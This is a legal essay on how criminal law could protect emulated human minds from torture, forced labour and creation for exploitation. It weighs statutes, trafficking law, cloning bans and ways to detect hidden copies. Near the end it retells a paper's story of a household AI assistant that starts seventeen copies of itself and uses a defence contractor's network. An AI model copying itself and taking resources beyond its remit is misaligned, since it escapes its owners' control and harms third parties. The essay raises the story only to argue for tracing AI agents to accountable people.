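The closest human parallel to an attack on a simulated body is sexual violence in virtual reality. *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape* (McGlynn and Rigotti, 2025) begins with a British police investigation, reported in 2024, into a sexual attack by a group of strangers on a teenage girl's avatar, the figure that represented her in a virtual world. The police said she suffered the same psychological and emotional trauma as someone who has been physically assaulted. McGlynn and Rigotti argue that these worlds aim to make users feel present in another body, in answer to sceptics who called the crime imaginary and said that she could have taken off her headset. Some users wear suits that transmit touch, and others report a "phantom touch" without one. McGlynn and Rigotti think existing criminal law could apply to some of these attacks, and propose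 a new offence of intimate intrusion for others.

The sceptics' reply does not apply to a copy, which has no headset to remove. But nobody doubted that the girl could be traumatised. Her case shows that an attack on a virtual body can hurt whoever experiences that body, but it leaves open whether a copy experiences anything. In *Mind Crime* (2025), a book reviewed by Ethics Unwrapped, Nathan Rourke addresses that question by pointing out that grief involves no pain receptors, and that stimulating certain brain regions can cause pain without any signal from the body's nerves. Pain therefore doesn't require signals from the body, but it may still require a brain, and Rourke himself is not certain that digital minds can be conscious.

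Isolating a copy may not count as torture under American federal law, which recognises mental suffering only if it results from one of four causes: inflicting or threatening severe physical pain, using mind-altering substances or similar procedures, threatening imminent death, or threatening to do any of these things to someone else. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004) concludes that this list is exclusive. Someone who leaves a copy alone in an empty room has not clearly done any of the four. A prosecutor would have to argue that isolation is a procedure "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". That seems arguable if the isolation lasted a year, though the defence would reply that the defendant applied no procedure.

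In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", the copy spends months alone while only seconds pass for the operator. Later, police officers go home for the holiday and leave a man's copy running at a thousand years a minute. If copies were persons, Article 1 would exclude the operator, who is a private contractor, and cover the officers, who are punishing the copy for its source's crime. The operator and the officers would all be guilty in Queensland if the court measured isolation by the copy's own time, as it should measure detention. The UN's standard rules for prisons forbid solitary confinement for more than 15 consecutive days, and a copy running at a thousand times human speed would reach that limit in less than 22 minutes.

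### What a reset erases

Torture usually leaves evidence in its survivors. McIlroy (2016), in *Prosecuting Sexual Violence as Torture*, suggests that American prosecutors could prove a victim's mental harm through witnesses, experts and medical records. After the last reset, the employee's copy would show no such harm in any psychiatric examination. It sleeps well and has no flashbacks, and its last memory is of going about Ana's life.

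The need to prove lasting harm could defeat a charge under American federal law, even if Congress extended the offence to private torturers and to copies. The statute defines severe mental pain or suffering as "the prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four listed causes. The U.S. Department of Justice took this to mean mental damage of "some lasting duration". It rejected an earlier official opinion that the harm had to last for months or years, but it also cited a 2003 civil case, *Villeda Aldana v. Fresh Del Monte Produce*. The plaintiffs had spent a night at gunpoint under repeated death threats. The court called it an ordeal but dismissed the torture claim because they had alleged no prolonged harm.

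The employee could rely on that case, because no instance suffered for longer than a day and nothing remained of its suffering afterwards. A charge of attempted torture might not help, because he could say he always meant to reset the copy and so never intended lasting harm. On this reasoning, a torturer has a stronger defence the more reliably he erases his victim's memory.

The prosecutor's simplest answer is that the requirement of prolonged harm applies only to *mental* suffering. If the employee burned the simulated hand, he inflicted severe physical pain, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the harm lasted. The defence would say that someone with no body can't have physical pain. But people who have lost a leg often feel pain in the missing foot, and we don't call that pain merely mental. This answer seems right, though an employee who inflicted only terror or grief could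 still argue that the harm wasn't prolonged.

Harm can also become prolonged while the torture continues. The U.S. Department of Justice cites the case of a boy whom fighters in Africa seized at 14 and kept as a child soldier for three to four years, drugging him and threatening his life. A court found that his mental harm had become prolonged during that time. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through three years in about 26 hours. But Ana's tortured copy ran at ordinary speed, so each instance had only a day, which looks more like the night at gunpoint. This test could therefore make the employee's guilt depend on the speed of his computer, which would be strange.

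The defence that a reset copy suffers no prolonged mental harm is weakest when the copy is compared with a human victim in the same position. Suppose a secret policeman terrorises a prisoner with mock executions for a day and then shoots him. The prisoner suffers no prolonged mental harm either, because he is dead, but a court would surely look for a way to avoid ruling that killing him meant he was not tortured. If a reset ends one person and starts another, the tortured instance is like the dead prisoner. If the same person continues but forgets, the instance is like a woman who is drugged and raped and remembers nothing in the morning. Her amnesia may make the crime harder to prove, but it does not excuse the rapist.

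The employee's argument still has some merit, because much of the harm of torture is what it does to the rest of a person's life. The Department of Justice describes four plaintiffs whom soldiers had beaten and subjected to Russian roulette. Years later, all four still had nightmares or anxiety, and three had been unable to work. A reset spares the victim such lasting effects, so a torturer who resets his copy does less harm than one who lets it remember. That seems a good reason to reduce his sentence, at least if he did it from pity. It is not a reason to acquit him, since someone still went through the day of pain. Resets can also make torture worse by preventing the victim from learning what is coming and finding ways to endure it. Ana's copy meets the employee for the first time on each of the thirty days.

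The main fault is that the definition replaces suffering with its after-effects. The philosopher Henry Shue and the law professor David Luban criticized the American statute for this in a 2012 article, cited in Melzer's United Nations report. They were writing about human prisoners, but the problem is much worse when a torturer can delete the after-effects at will.

Queensland's phrase "whether temporary or permanent" already closes most of the gap. For digital minds, a legislature could spell out the rest:

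> A person commits torture if he intentionally causes a protected mind severe physical, mental or emotional pain or suffering. This applies whether or not the suffering lasts, the victim feels it through a simulated body, or anyone later erases the victim's memory of it, returns the victim to an earlier state or ends the victim's existence. A court must measure the duration of the suffering by the time the victim experiences.

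The clause on ending the victim's existence applies if the employee deletes the copy instead of resetting it. A court could also treat a reset as an aggravating factor if he used it to hide the crime or to torture a victim who didn't remember the earlier abuse.

### Threats to the source and consent to torture

The employee could also use the copy to extort Ana. Suppose he sends her a recording of its screams and threatens to torture it again tomorrow unless she transfers her savings. His aim of coercing Ana, "a third person", would meet Article 1's purpose requirement for the torture of the copy. Ana suffers as well. American law recognizes that a threat that another person will imminently undergo severe pain can cause mental torture, which would cover a threat to the copy if it is a separate person. If Ana and the copy are one person, as Rothblatt believes, the employee has threatened Ana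 herself, which also counts.

However, the federal offence covers only victims in the torturer's custody or physical control. The emulated Ana might qualify if the employee can pause or delete her through his job, but a living Ana at home would not. Blackmail or extortion would be the better charge on her behalf, because it doesn't depend on whether the copy is real. If the employee had tortured no copy and had faked the recording with a synthetic voice and a chatbot trained on her messages, Ana would be just as frightened and the blackmail just as complete.

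Ana might agree to the torture, either for money or because she feels guilty about something and wants a version of herself to suffer for it. The leading English case on consent to pain is *R v Brown* (1993). A group of men had inflicted injuries on one another during consensual sadomasochistic sex, and the House of Lords upheld their convictions by three votes to two. The majority held that consent is no defence to actual bodily harm or worse unless the activity falls within an accepted exception such as surgery or sport. The dissenting judges thought that the law of violence should not apply to what the men did in private.

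Ana's consent fails on either view of identity. If the copy is a separate person, she has agreed to somebody else's torture, which no legal system allows. If the copy is Ana, the majority's rule in *Brown* would make her consent ineffective, as it did the men's, at least if torturing a copy counts as bodily harm. The dissenters' argument doesn't help her either, because the men in *Brown* had themselves agreed to what was being done to them and used a code word when they wanted to stop. A copy that wakes to find itself being punished for Ana's guilt has agreed to nothing since it came into existence, and the employee could ignore any code word it used.

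Whether a copy can itself consent is a harder question. Suppose a source who enjoys pain makes a copy, and the copy enjoys it too, knows the truth about its situation and can stop at any moment. Under *Brown*, the law might still intervene, but much of the majority's reasoning concerned infection, injury and the danger of losing control, and a simulated body need not get infected or bleed to death. The dissenters' view seems better here, provided that the copy itself controls when the pain stops and the operator has not edited it to make it agree.

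### Proving that a copy suffered

Pain is difficult to prove even in human beings. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that there is no objective way to measure it, and quoted a specialist who wrote that doctors depend on what patients communicate through words and behaviour. Courts can generally still judge whether someone was in pain because witnesses have bodies much like the jurors'. A copy's words deserve less trust, since whoever controls it may have edited them. That person could remove the copy's ability to complain without reducing its pain, or make it report that it feels fine.

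Queensland Courts tell jurors in their directions that to inflict pain is "to cause it to be felt" and that the victim's evidence is not necessarily conclusive. Jurors could therefore reject a copy's denial that it suffered, or find that it didn't suffer even though it screamed. To decide, they need evidence that doesn't depend on the copy's own reports.

An emulation's human original provides a standard of comparison. An expert could compare the copy's file with Ana's snapshot to find out what the employee changed. If the employee kept records of the run, the expert could look for the activity that accompanies severe pain in human brains and check that it reached the systems for emotion and attention. These records might be far more detailed than any scan of a living brain, but they would show only that the copy went through the process that accompanies pain in people. To conclude that the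 copy felt pain, the court would rely on the legislature's decision to treat human emulations as able to feel, which it need not reopen at every trial.

The expert should not load the snapshot and repeat the employee's commands to see what happens, because that would torture another copy to prove that the employee had tortured the last one. If there are no records, the prosecutor should instead prove what the employee did. The law could let jurors infer that an emulation suffered severely if he did something to it that would cause severe suffering in a human, unless there is evidence that he had first disabled its capacity to feel such suffering. He is best placed to produce that evidence, and once he has, the prosecutor should have to disprove it.

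Proof would be much harder for an AI system built from scratch, which has no original for comparison and may have learned to describe pain from human writing. A committee that listed such a system as protected would have had to identify some sign of suffering, perhaps an internal state that the system gives up other goals to avoid without being trained to. The prosecutor would then have to prove that this sign was present during the offence. Many prosecutions would probably fail, including some in which the system may really have suffered. That is a reason to regulate how companies treat such systems, but not to lower the criminal standard of proof.

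When prosecutors can't prove that a copy suffered but the accused clearly meant it to, they could charge him with attempt. The federal torture offence already works this way in effect, because the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that an act intended to inflict severe pain is enough, whether or not the victim feels any. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused believed his victim could feel, so that the charge couldn't be used to punish people for what they do to ordinary software.

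### Games and other depictions

Millions of people shoot, burn and dismember characters in video games, and a torture offence must not criminalise them for it. In a typical game, an injured soldier screams because a programmer linked a recording to a falling health score. If we muted the recording and hid the animation, only the score would remain. If we did the same to Ana's copy, the copy would still be in pain. A rough test for separating suffering from its depiction is whether anything that could be suffering remains when nobody can see or hear the display.

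The test works less well for a character that a language model plays. The model uses the text expressing the character's agony to produce its next words, so removing the display changes the process. The model may be like an actor who plays a torture victim without being in agony, or it may have no experiences at all. Under the listing procedure, a player who torments such a character commits no offence unless the committee has listed the underlying system. Even then, the prosecutor would have to prove that the system suffered, and couldn't do so from the text alone.

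In the fictional case of "USS Callister", a 2017 episode of *Black Mirror*, what looks like a mere depiction has real victims. Robert Daly, a programmer, makes conscious digital copies of his colleagues and imprisons them in a private version of his company's online game. When a woman disobeys, he removes her mouth and nose, so she feels that she is suffocating but can't die. He has also forced one man to obey by killing a copy of the man's son in front of him. Daly isn't an official, so Article 1 doesn't cover him. In California he could argue that he caused no bodily injury, though his purpose was plainly sadistic. The Queensland offence would cover him if the copies were persons.

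Someone who wandered into Daly's game might think the crew were ordinary characters and shoot one for fun. He should be guilty only if he knew they were protected minds or consciously ignored signs of it, such as a character who calls him by name and begs him to contact her sister. If Daly shot an ordinary game character believing it was a copy, he could be guilty of an attempt.

A legislature might also want to ban games that depict the torture of digital minds, on the theory that they encourage real torture. Such a ban would probably fail in the United States, where in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to children because the games are protected speech. A torture offence that requires a victim who can suffer avoids that objection, because Daly's treatment of his colleagues is conduct rather than speech, just as it would be if he had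 locked them in his basement.

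## Making it a crime to create a copy for these purposes

Detention, forced labour and torture are crimes against someone who already exists, so police who rely on these laws have to wait for a victim. With digital minds, that may be too late. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through a day of torture in less than 90 seconds. The employee started a thousand workers from one file, and if the police had freed them all but missed the file, he could have started another thousand that evening. Legislators might therefore want to punish anyone who makes a copy for exploitation or torture, even if nobody then exploits or tortures it.

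The offence has to cover people who make or keep snapshots, which are stored copies that aren't running, for exploitation or torture. Torture could begin within a second of starting a copy, so the police can prevent it only while the copy is still a snapshot. An offence that covered only starting a copy would give them hardly any extra time. A charge of attempt would usually fail against someone who has only made or kept a snapshot. In England, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and someone who is keeping a file until he can afford a server is still preparing.

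Punishing someone for starting an instance is useful mainly because this can be easier to prove than mistreatment. Server records might show that the employee started a thousand copies and had customers waiting for their work, but not how he treated the copies. Punishing the act of creation also fits the most promising answer to the non-identity problem, that a maker can wrong someone by creating her as a thing to be used, even if her life is worth living.

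### Trafficking as a model

Trafficking law already punishes people for what they do before the exploitation begins. The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), which lawyers usually call the Palermo Protocol, obliges the countries that join it to make trafficking a crime. Its definition has three elements:

- *Act.* The trafficker recruits, transports, transfers, harbours or receives a person.
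- *Means.* He uses force, threats, abduction, fraud, deception or the abuse of power or of someone's vulnerability, or pays a person who has control over the victim to consent.
- *Purpose.* He does this in order to exploit the victim. Exploitation includes at least sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery, servitude and the removal of organs.

A trafficker is guilty even if he never achieves his purpose. If a driver abducts a woman to work in a brothel and police stop his van on the way there, he has already committed the crime.

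The employee clearly has the purpose, and "harbours" describes what he does with the workers once they are running. But none of the verbs covers bringing a person into existence, because the drafters assumed that victims would already exist. National laws vary. England's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires the trafficker to arrange or facilitate the victim's travel, and the workers have never travelled. American federal law also covers anyone who "obtains by any means" a person for forced labour, and a prosecutor could argue that creating a person is a way of obtaining one. A new statute should add creation to the list of acts.

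The means are harder to match. A company that pays Ana to sign for her copies can fairly be described as paying someone with control over the victim, and a copy that wakes on a stranger's server is vulnerable. But before a copy wakes, there is nobody to threaten or deceive. The employee's lawyer would say that his client used no improper means on the workers when he created them, and it is hard to see what he could have used.

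If the victim is under 18, the protocol requires only an act and an exploitative purpose, not the use of any of the listed means, according to IOM, the UN's migration agency. Under the protocol's text, published by UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, an adult's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant only if the trafficker used one of those means.

The reasons for the children's rule apply even more strongly to a new copy. A child depends on adults and can't judge or resist what they propose, so under the law it doesn't matter how they got the child to come along. A copy may have an adult's judgment, but it can't go to a neighbour for help as a ten-year-old might, and its maker decides what it sees, whether it remembers yesterday and whether it runs tomorrow.

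However, the means element is useful for adults because it keeps trafficking law from applying to people who recruit willing adults for unpleasant jobs. If the law treated copies as children forever, a friend who helped a free copy move to a badly run company might be a trafficker, even though the copy had thought about it and wanted to go. The children's rule should therefore apply to the creation of a copy and to whatever its maker does with it while he controls it. Once the copy has had a real chance to leave, the adult rule should apply.

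Without the means element, the definition of exploitation must exclude some of the conduct that element excluded. If exploitation meant any hard or badly paid work, many employers would count as traffickers. Under the narrower test taken from slavery law, the maker must intend to control the copy as an owner controls a thing. Someone who starts a copy to offer it a job, and will let it go if it refuses, doesn't have that intent.

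### Laws against creating life

Several legal systems go further and punish creation itself, although the creatures they have in mind are embryos, clones and animals.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, prohibits creating human embryos for research, but lets countries permit other research on embryos if they protect them adequately. A scientist may therefore be free to study an embryo left over from fertility treatment, but not to create one for study. Similarly, anyone in France who creates a human embryo for industrial or commercial purposes faces seven years in prison, according to the text quoted in French Business Law's *Article L2163-3 of the French Public Health Code*.

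These rules show that a law can make the crime depend on why someone created a life. But few people think an early embryo feels anything, so the rules rest on an idea of human dignity, and anyone who doesn't share it may see no point in distinguishing between the two embryos. With copies, the purpose matters because it predicts, though imperfectly, what will happen to somebody. A man who makes a copy to save a dying friend and enslaves it a year later has not committed a creation offence, so the prosecutor would have to charge him with slavery.

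Cloning bans apply regardless of purpose. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) forbids any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead. The ban was partly meant to stop people from using clones as instruments. According to the *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998), it holds even in an imagined case without that danger, because no third party should decide a person's genetic make-up in advance.

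That last argument seems stronger for copies than for clones. A clone inherits only genes and starts its own life as a baby, while someone who copies Ana decides in advance what the copy will remember, whom it will love and what it will fear. Still, a total ban on copying digital minds would be a mistake, because it would prevent a technician from copying Ana out of a burning server room and stop her from making a copy that she meant to set free. The existing bans don't cover her copies, since the protocol defines "identical" as having the same genes in the cell nucleus, and a copy has no cells.

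Cloning law also shows that legislators who fear a technology that doesn't exist yet can easily set disproportionate penalties, and they could do the same with copying minds. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being. Germany punishes cloning with up to five years in prison, as DRZE's *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany* explains. In France, a government answer to a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species, punishable by thirty years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million. Just providing cells for cloning is punishable by ten years, according to French Business Law's *Article L2163-2*. Under the 2004 law discussed in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 46147*, joining a group formed to prepare the crime carries life imprisonment, more than the thirty years for committing it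 alone.

Germany's Animal Welfare Act bans *Qualzucht*, or "torture breeding". Section 11b prohibits breeding vertebrates, or altering them by biotechnology, if existing knowledge gives reason to expect certain inherited defects that cause pain, suffering or harm (Bundesamt für Justiz, *TierSchG*, 2023). *Das Qualzuchtverbot des § 11b TierSchG in der Rechtsprechung* (Jerzembek, 2025) summarises how courts have applied the ban. Officials can stop a breeder of hairless Sphynx cats, which lack working whiskers, before any kitten is born, because they need only show that harm is to be expected. Any deliberate multiplication of animals counts as breeding, whatever the breeder's aim. Austria classes such breeding as cruelty to animals (JUSLINE, *§ 5 TSchG Verbot der Tierquälerei*).

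Section 11b would not cover Ana's case, because it concerns suffering that comes from how an animal is made. Ana's copies are made without defects and suffer because of what the employee does to them. Similarly, a man who breeds healthy puppies in order to torture them does not violate section 11b by breeding them. But the section would be a good model for a law against the damaged emulations that Sandberg feared, since a laboratory that starts a copy from a scan with half the pain-regulating circuits missing may have no bad purpose. Jerzembek reports that courts refuse to treat the French bulldog's distorted shape as the breed's new normal state. Under a similar rule, a company that had been editing Ana for years could not claim that the miserable version was now the standard by which to judge her.

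American law on animal fighting covers the puppies, at least if their owner means them to fight. *Title 7—Agriculture § 2156*, published by govinfo, makes it a crime to knowingly buy, sell, possess, train or transport an animal for the purpose of having it fight, even if no fight takes place. The section doesn't mention breeding, but someone who breeds fighting cocks also possesses the chicks. Congress added possession and training later, according to the amendment notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. The older version concentrated on moving animals across state lines, much as English trafficking law concentrates on travel. The comparison doesn't hold for snapshots, because a fighting cock is already a victim, while Ana's snapshot is a file from which someone could make one.

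The table shows what each approach would punish if a legislature rewrote it for digital minds.

| Approach | Copy made for slavery or torture | Copy made and set free | Damaged copy likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on creating embryos for research | Only if made for research | No | Only if made for research |
| Ban on cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on torture breeding | No | No | Yes |
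| Animal-fighting law, with exploitation or torture in place of fighting | Yes | No | No |

The animal-fighting approach gets the first two columns right, but no single approach gets all three. A legislature could deal with damaged copies in a separate, milder offence modelled on section 11b.

### A model offence

The main offence might read as follows.

> A person commits an offence if he makes, obtains or keeps a snapshot of a protected mind, or starts an instance from one, intending to exploit or torture a copy or knowing that someone else intends to. He must know the facts that make the mind protected, or be aware of a substantial risk that they exist and ignore it without good reason. If nobody has started an instance, the prosecutor must also prove a practical step towards the exploitation or torture, such as renting hardware, editing the file or looking for customers. The offence applies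 whether or not the source consented, the accused used force or deception, or anyone carried out the plan. Anyone who orders or pays for such an act, with the same intention and knowledge, commits the same offence. The accused has a defence if he held a licence for what he did, or if he freely gave up the plan and destroyed every snapshot he held for it before anyone started an instance.

"Exploit" and "torture" would have the same meanings as in the offences against running copies. The first paragraph contains the purpose element, which requires that the accused act for a further aim. It also covers a dealer who has no interest in torture himself but sells to a customer who has told him he wants to torture the copy. England's trafficking offence is stricter, because it also applies if the trafficker *ought* to know that someone else is likely to exploit the victim. That seems too strict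 here, because it could send a careless administrator at a hosting company to prison for a customer's plans.

The source's consent makes no difference because the offence protects the copy. Ana would be guilty if she made a copy of herself to use as a slave. Copying her mind without her consent remains a separate, lesser offence against her, and a prosecutor could charge the employee with both.

A person who abandons the plan has a defence, which is meant to encourage people to change their minds. Without it, someone who had made a snapshot and rented a server, then changed their mind, would have no legal incentive to delete the file. The defence ends once an instance is running, because deleting a running copy might kill someone. Ordinary backups need no exception, since a company that keeps one to protect the person copied doesn't intend to exploit anyone.

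The employee's crime depends on why he kept Ana's unopened snapshot. If he kept it as a spare in case the workers' file became corrupted, he intended to exploit a copy and had already rented the machine to do it on. He is then guilty of creating a copy for exploitation, even though he would have used the spare only if something went wrong. If he kept it because he was infatuated with Ana and wanted something of hers, he is guilty only of copying her without consent. The file would be the same in either case, so the jury would have to look at his messages, his payments and what he did with the other copies. His treatment of the workers is strong evidence against him, but it doesn't prove what he intended for every file he owned. Either way, his sentence for the snapshot should be much lower than for starting the workers, because the snapshot has not yet brought anyone into existence.

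A buyer who orders fifty captive bookkeepers made from Ana's file commits the offence when he places the order, even if the seller is a swindler or an undercover police officer who never makes the copies. A customer who pays only for finished accounts hasn't ordered any copies, so the law on profiting from forced labour fits his case better.

Germany's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) aims to prevent German demand from leading to the production of embryos for their stem cells. It let researchers import only cell lines that already existed on 1 January 2002, so that no order from Germany could cause anyone to destroy a new embryo. (Parliament later moved the date to 2007.) A cut-off date would fail with digital minds, since an old snapshot can produce new victims as easily as a fresh one. France's approach is more useful, because a buyer can order copies from a foreign server without leaving home. The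 French offence of giving cells for cloning applies to French nationals and residents even if they do it abroad.

### The accused who thought it was only software

The employee may tell the court that he never thought he was hurting anyone, because Ana's copies were only software. Some people who say this will be lying, but others will believe it, and many philosophers would agree with them.

If the prosecutor had to prove that the accused *knew* the copy could feel, nearly everyone would be acquitted, because nobody knows this in the way that one knows a gun is loaded. The law could instead require only recklessness, meaning that the accused was aware of a serious risk that the copy could feel and ignored it. But suppose two engineers run the same system in the same way. One has read the research and thinks there is a 20% chance that the system suffers, while the other is certain that no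 computer could ever feel anything. Only the first engineer would be guilty, so the law would give people a reason to avoid the research.

The model offence avoids this because it requires the accused to know or suspect how the file was made (for example, from a scan of a human brain), not that the mind is sentient. The legislature has already decided, on expert advice, which kinds of mind to protect. The accused's opinion about whether such minds feel is therefore irrelevant, just as a man who shoots a protected eagle can't defend himself by saying that birds feel no pain. The employee's excuse fails because he copied Ana from the servers of a company that hosts emulated people and knew that she was one of them.

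The excuse is much better for a shopkeeper who pays $5 a month for a program called "Office Assistant" and has no idea that it contains an emulated woman in a sealed room. Whether he is guilty depends on the standard the legislature chooses.

If the crime requires knowledge, the shopkeeper is innocent, and so is a buyer who suspects the truth but chooses not to ask. American courts have partly closed that loophole. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A recklessness standard would cover more people, including a shopkeeper whose assistant keeps asking him to ring its sister and who recognizes this as a sign that something is wrong but simply turns off the sound.

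Under a duty to check, the shopkeeper would be guilty even if he noticed nothing, because he should have found out. American law on child sex trafficking comes close to this. If the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to observe the victim, the prosecutor need not prove that he knew or suspected she was under 18. That is defensible because people can usually tell roughly how old somebody is. But nobody can tell an emulation from a good chatbot by talking to it, so the same rule would punish the shopkeeper for missing a difference he couldn't detect.

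A duty to check makes sense only for people with access to the relevant records. Hosting companies, marketplaces that sell minds or assistants, and firms that order them in bulk could ask where a file came from and how it was trained or scanned, and refuse any file without that history. Section 11b is again a useful guide to the penalty. A negligent German breeder can be fined up to €12,500, half the maximum for a deliberate breach, while cruelty can lead to three years in prison. For copies, prison should require at least recklessness, and businesses that fail to check should pay fines that exceed the cost of checking.

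### Thoughts, vagueness and research

Critics would say that the offence punishes people for their thoughts, because two men could hold identical files and one would go to prison for what he hopes to do with his. Criminal law fairly often makes guilt depend on intent. In England, a trespasser who enters a house meaning to steal commits burglary even if he takes nothing. But the burglar has at least entered someone's house, while the man with the file may have done nothing visible since he got it. The main evidence against him might be his diary, and people write down many things they will never do.

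This is why the model offence requires a practical step when nobody has started an instance. France's severe law against preparing to clone human beings has a similar safeguard, since the preparation must include at least one material act. The requirement will sometimes delay action against a dangerous man who has only made plans. But he would still be guilty of copying Ana without her consent, so the police could take the file from him.

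An American court could also find the statute too vague to enforce. The Supreme Court strikes down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a clause that lengthened defendants' sentences if their earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". "Exploitation" would be just as doubtful if the statute didn't define it. Section 11b of Germany's Animal Welfare Act, which restricts breeding that causes animals to suffer, suggests how a general rule can be made clearer. For years, courts worked out its meaning one breed at a time. *Novellierung des Tierschutzgesetzes* (Hinsberger, 2024), a presentation on pigeon breeding, describes a government plan to add a list of symptoms, such as inherited blindness, deafness or shortness of breath, so that breeders could tell in advance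 whether a mating was illegal. A statute on copies could similarly list examples, such as keeping a copy that has asked to leave, selling one, or resetting one because it refused to work.

Research needs a more specific rule than a general exception, and existing laws on creating life treat it differently. Germany's Section 11b exempts altered animals that are necessary for scientific purposes, while the Oviedo Convention prohibits creating human embryos for research. The German exemption seems too generous for digital minds, because a company could describe almost anything it does with a thousand captive copies as research. A flat ban would be too severe, since doctors might learn from willing copies how to treat brain diseases. Requiring a licence is a compromise. Scientists who work on isolated circuits or generic models would not need one, because these are not protected minds. Some cautious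 universities would probably still refuse to approve borderline projects, but the law can make such refusals less likely by letting researchers ask the committee for a binding answer beforehand.

Novelists and game designers are at less risk of prosecution. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), which concerned a man who sold videos of dogfights, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The ruling did not affect the laws against dogfighting itself. A writer who invents a tortured copy has no victim. The difficult case is a writer who asks a listed AI system to speak as a prisoner in agony. She lacks the intention the offence requires, because she wants a convincing scene and does not want anyone to be in pain.

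### Moratoriums, licences and design standards

An offence defined by purpose does not cover people who create suffering by accident or through indifference, and they may end up causing most of it. Three other approaches are meant to cover them.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He worries that machines might suffer in ways we don't recognise, and that copying could multiply the suffering enormously before anyone noticed. Enforcing a moratorium doesn't require proof of anyone's motives, and it protects even minds that no committee has listed. But "knowingly risks" covers a great deal. The median forecast in Caviola and Saad's survey gives a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030, and a company's managers who take that seriously arguably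 run the risk whenever they train a leading AI system. Governments would be asking a large industry to stop because of a harm that might not exist. Once emulated people like Ana exist, a moratorium also wouldn't protect them from thieves, because a thief who ignores the law against stealing them will also ignore a pause on research.

Licensing would allow the creation of digital minds under supervision, as British law does for embryos. The UK, which has not joined the Oviedo Convention, lets scientists create embryos for research if a regulator has licensed the project, but they may not keep an embryo for more than 14 days. Rothblatt's staged procedure in IEET is similar, and regulators would also want clinical trials before companies could sell the software. She compares the remaining danger to that of drugs that regulators withdraw after approving them, and accepts that developers may inadvertently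 create "some tortured minds". Unlike a drug, however, a digital mind could itself suffer when something goes wrong.

Licensing makes prosecution easier because the absence of a licence is easy to prove. Jerzembek describes a German breeder whom a court ordered in 2025 to pay about €138,000, including the money from selling the animals, for breeding commercially without a permit. The court did not need to decide how much any of the animals had suffered. A prosecutor could secure a conviction against Ana's employee just as simply, by showing that he ran a thousand protected minds and had no licence to create one. But a conviction for lacking a licence would badly understate what he did, and a licensed company could still mistreat its copies in secret. Licensing therefore works best alongside the purpose offence, as a lesser charge that the prosecutor can fall back on.

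Design standards regulate the mind itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that sentient digital minds must be able to ask to leave, to express their interests freely and accurately, and to refuse tasks for good reasons. It also suggests that the law might forbid reloading a saved copy that had objected to it. These rules would help everyone else in the system, because a mind that can report its own state accurately is a better witness and one that can refuse tasks is harder to exploit by accident.

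The word "accurately" is the weak point, because no engineer can yet test whether an AI system's reports about its feelings are true. An emulated human mostly meets the standards already, since Ana can complain, refuse and ask to leave. For her copies, the standards would matter mainly as a ban on removing these abilities. American law makes it a crime to possess a gun with its serial number filed off, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to remove the number. There are also few honest reasons to delete a copy's ability to refuse, and an investigator can detect the deletion by comparing the copy with Ana's snapshot, without settling what the copy feels.

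The ban on reloading would have applied to the employee on the second day, because the instance he tortured on the first day would certainly have objected to his starting it again. He started it 29 more times. He could try to avoid the rule by resetting each copy before it could speak, so the law should treat a copy as having objected if its operator gave it no chance to answer.

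## Detecting the crime, counting offences and dealing with seized copies

Police usually learn of a kidnapping because someone is missing, but nobody went missing when the employee copied Ana. Ana carried on as before, the workers couldn't send a message, and the copy he tortured forgot each day before the next began. If he kept the server in his garage or rented one abroad, neighbours would have heard nothing. Unless he boasted or fell out with an accomplice, investigators would have to find traces of the copying, the running copies or his earnings from them.

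### Finding a hidden copy

The best chance of detecting illegal copying comes during the theft. If Ana's file is one to three petabytes, sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take nine to 28 days. A transfer that large would stand out in the company's access logs, if someone reads them and the thief can't alter them. The law could require hosting companies to store these logs with an outside body and to tell a digital mind whenever anyone opens or copies her file, much as banks notify customers of payments. But the logs would help little if the company's own managers ordered the copying.

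The next chance to detect the crime comes when the thief looks for somewhere to run the file. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes linking every AI agent's actions to an identifiable human, much as banks must check who their customers are. The proposal is aimed at AI systems that cause harm. In the paper's opening story, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and three months later the FBI arrives because some program has been using a defence contractor's network. The same records could also lead police to victims, because nobody could rent server space for a thousand workers without linking them to an identifiable person. The records would not help if the thief owned the server.

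Companies already look for known images of child abuse by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and comparing it with a list. American law requires them to report what they find but not to search. Ana could register a hash of her snapshot too. However, an ordinary hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so the employee could defeat it by deleting one memory. A running worker would stop matching almost at once, because its experiences alter its state. Investigators could instead compare the general pattern of connections, much as some image tools can match a cropped photograph. This might still identify a copy after small edits and 300 days of new memories, but not after a heavy edit or encryption. It would also flag Ana's backups and any copy she had set free, so investigators should ask questions about a match before arresting anyone.

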